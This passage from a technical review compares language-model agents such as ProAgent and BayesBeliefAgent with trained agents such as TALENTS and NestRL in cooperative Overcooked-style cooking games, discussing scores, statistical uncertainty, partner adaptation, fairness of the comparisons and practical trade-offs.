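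BayesBeliefAgent won by about 320 points in Open with the logistics and sourcing partners. In the other seven settings, either TALENTS or GAMMA scored higher than every language-model agent, although BayesBeliefAgent with GPT-5.2 came within three points of TALENTS with the cooking partners in Open. TALENTS averaged 984 over Open and Ring, GAMMA 813 and BayesBeliefAgent 782.

The language-model agent's wins are also less certain than its losses. With the logistics partners in Open, the standard deviations were 410 for BayesBeliefAgent and 193 for TALENTS. If each average comes from five independent runs, the standard error of the difference is

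√(410²/5 + 193²/5) ≈ 203

BayesBeliefAgent thus led by about 1.6 standard errors, and by about 1.4 with the sourcing partners. By the same calculation, TALENTS led by more than four standard errors with the cooking and sourcing partners in Ring.

The results changed considerably when the partner could adapt too. With BayesBeliefAgent as first player and TALENTS as second, the pair scored 1,917 in Open and 1,792 in Ring. With the positions swapped, they scored 1,034 and 1,521. Two TALENTS agents scored 1,391 and 1,108, and two BayesBeliefAgents only 720 and 637. This suggests that BayesBeliefAgent can cooperate in Ring despite its poor results there, but it seems to need a partner that does much of the adapting.

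### Partners who can't follow every lead

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) tested a much newer language model with partners who adapt. In its version of Overcooked, a counter separates the two cooks, and every salad needs one ingredient from each side. The team has 40 steps to deliver any one of three salads. Since the cooks can't talk, the main difficulty is settling on the same salad. They play five games in a row, so each cook can learn from the earlier ones.

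To train their own agent, NestRL, Biswas and colleagues first trained a set of "followers" to play with simple programs that each make only one salad. They then froze the followers and trained NestRL to play with them. The followers learned to wait, choosing a salad after their partner in 86% of games, while NestRL learned to lead and chose first in 80%.

For comparison, the researchers ran ProAgent on GPT-6.1 without training. The prompt contained a map of the kitchen, the recipes, a list of reachable objects and summaries of earlier games with the same partner. As usual, the model chose hand-written skills rather than movements.

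ProAgent succeeded in every game with the single-salad programs. The next table gives success rates with followers that none of the agents had played with before. "Standard training" means practice with only the single-salad programs, and "nested training" means practice with followers.

| Agent | Followers who can make every salad | Followers who can make only some |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProAgent with GPT-6.1 | 89% | 33% |
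| NestRL | 82% | 77% |
| Five other trained agents, standard training | 35–56% | 28–41% |
| The same five, nested training | 68–92% | – |

When the partner could make anything, ProAgent did about as well as the best trained agents without playing any practice games. But this setting requires little inference, because the partner will follow almost any clear lead.

The harder version has six salads and three kinds of partner, each able to make only two of the salads. Teams get 80 steps per game. An agent that picked a salad at random and then played perfectly would succeed a third of the time, which is almost exactly ProAgent's average. ProAgent did learn something about its partners, since its success rate rose from 16% in the first game to 46% in the fifth.

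Biswas and colleagues attribute NestRL's success partly to probing. It picks up an ingredient and holds it to see how the partner reacts. But their figures suggest that memory matters more. NestRL's first ingredient suited the partner in 87% of games. An agent that guessed in the first of five games and was always right afterwards would achieve

1/5 × 1/3 + 4/5 ≈ 0.87

When NestRL chose the wrong first ingredient, the team usually failed even if NestRL then switched to a suitable one. ProAgent also had summaries of the earlier games, so it seems to have made poor use of information already in its prompt.

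The researchers also tried having language models choose individual moves instead of skills. The models often failed even at tasks one cook can do alone, so the main test used skills. The researchers don't report scores for this trial, but GPT-3.5 had the same weakness in the original ProAgent study.

In a separate study, 25 people delivered a salad in 80% of games with NestRL and 52% with PACE, another trained agent. Neither this study nor the human studies of TALENTS and PIP included a language-model agent.

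### How fair the comparisons are

The trained agents had far more experience of the game. The TALENTS policy was trained for 40 million steps, equivalent to 46 days of continuous play at ten steps per second. This training took about a day on a server with five graphics processors. Training the autoencoder took another four to six hours, and the practice population took further time. Yang and colleagues repeated the whole process for every layout.

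The language-model agents played no practice games, but people had to write rules, advice and skills for them. Comparing scores shows which agent plays better in a particular kitchen, but not which needs less preparation.

Both kinds of agent used skills in Goel and colleagues' experiment, so the comparison is fair in that respect. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, skills favour ProAgent because the trained agents had to choose every move themselves. ProAgent's 89% therefore depends on its path-finder as well as on GPT-6.1.

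The choice of partners probably favours the trained agents. NestRL's test partners came from the same training procedure as its practice partners, with different random seeds. TALENTS may have had a similar advantage in the direct comparison. Goel and colleagues don't specify which practice partners they used, but TALENTS's usual ones have preferences about the same nine activities as the test partners, with the same rewards and penalties.

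In Li and colleagues' results, this familiarity helped TALENTS in Open, where it scored 842 after practising with partners similar to the test partners and 710 to 721 after practising with other kinds. Familiarity made almost no difference in Hallway.

Neither comparison reports how long the language models took to reply or whether the game kept running in the meantime. GPT-4o took about 0.9 seconds per reply in the solo kitchen tests described earlier. At ten steps per second, BayesBeliefAgent's skills normally last three seconds at most, so its cook would stand idle for at least 0.9 of every 3.9 seconds, or about 23% of a live game. If the game paused for each reply, the published scores probably overstate how well BayesBeliefAgent would do with a person.

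### Choosing an approach

For a new game, a language-model agent is more practical than a trained one if somebody can write its skills and the game allows some delay. A trained agent needs a simulator and a population of practice partners before it can play. ProAgent's results with GPT-6.1 show that a language-model agent can do very well without practice if its partner follows its lead.

Training is easier to justify for a game that many people will play in the same few kitchens. Trained agents respond almost instantly, and they did much better in Ring. They also did better in Forced Coordination, although no agent did well there.

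Trained agents and language models both struggle with partners who have unusual habits. Li and colleagues acknowledge that TALENTS can adapt only to partners who resemble those in its training data. If a designer can anticipate the habit, training an agent with such partners is probably still the most reliable solution. A language model can describe a habit that nobody anticipated, but GPT-6.1 still failed in more than half of its fifth games with partners who could make only some of the salads. Ordinary code could keep a list of the ingredients each partner has used and add it to the prompt, but Biswas and colleagues did not test this.
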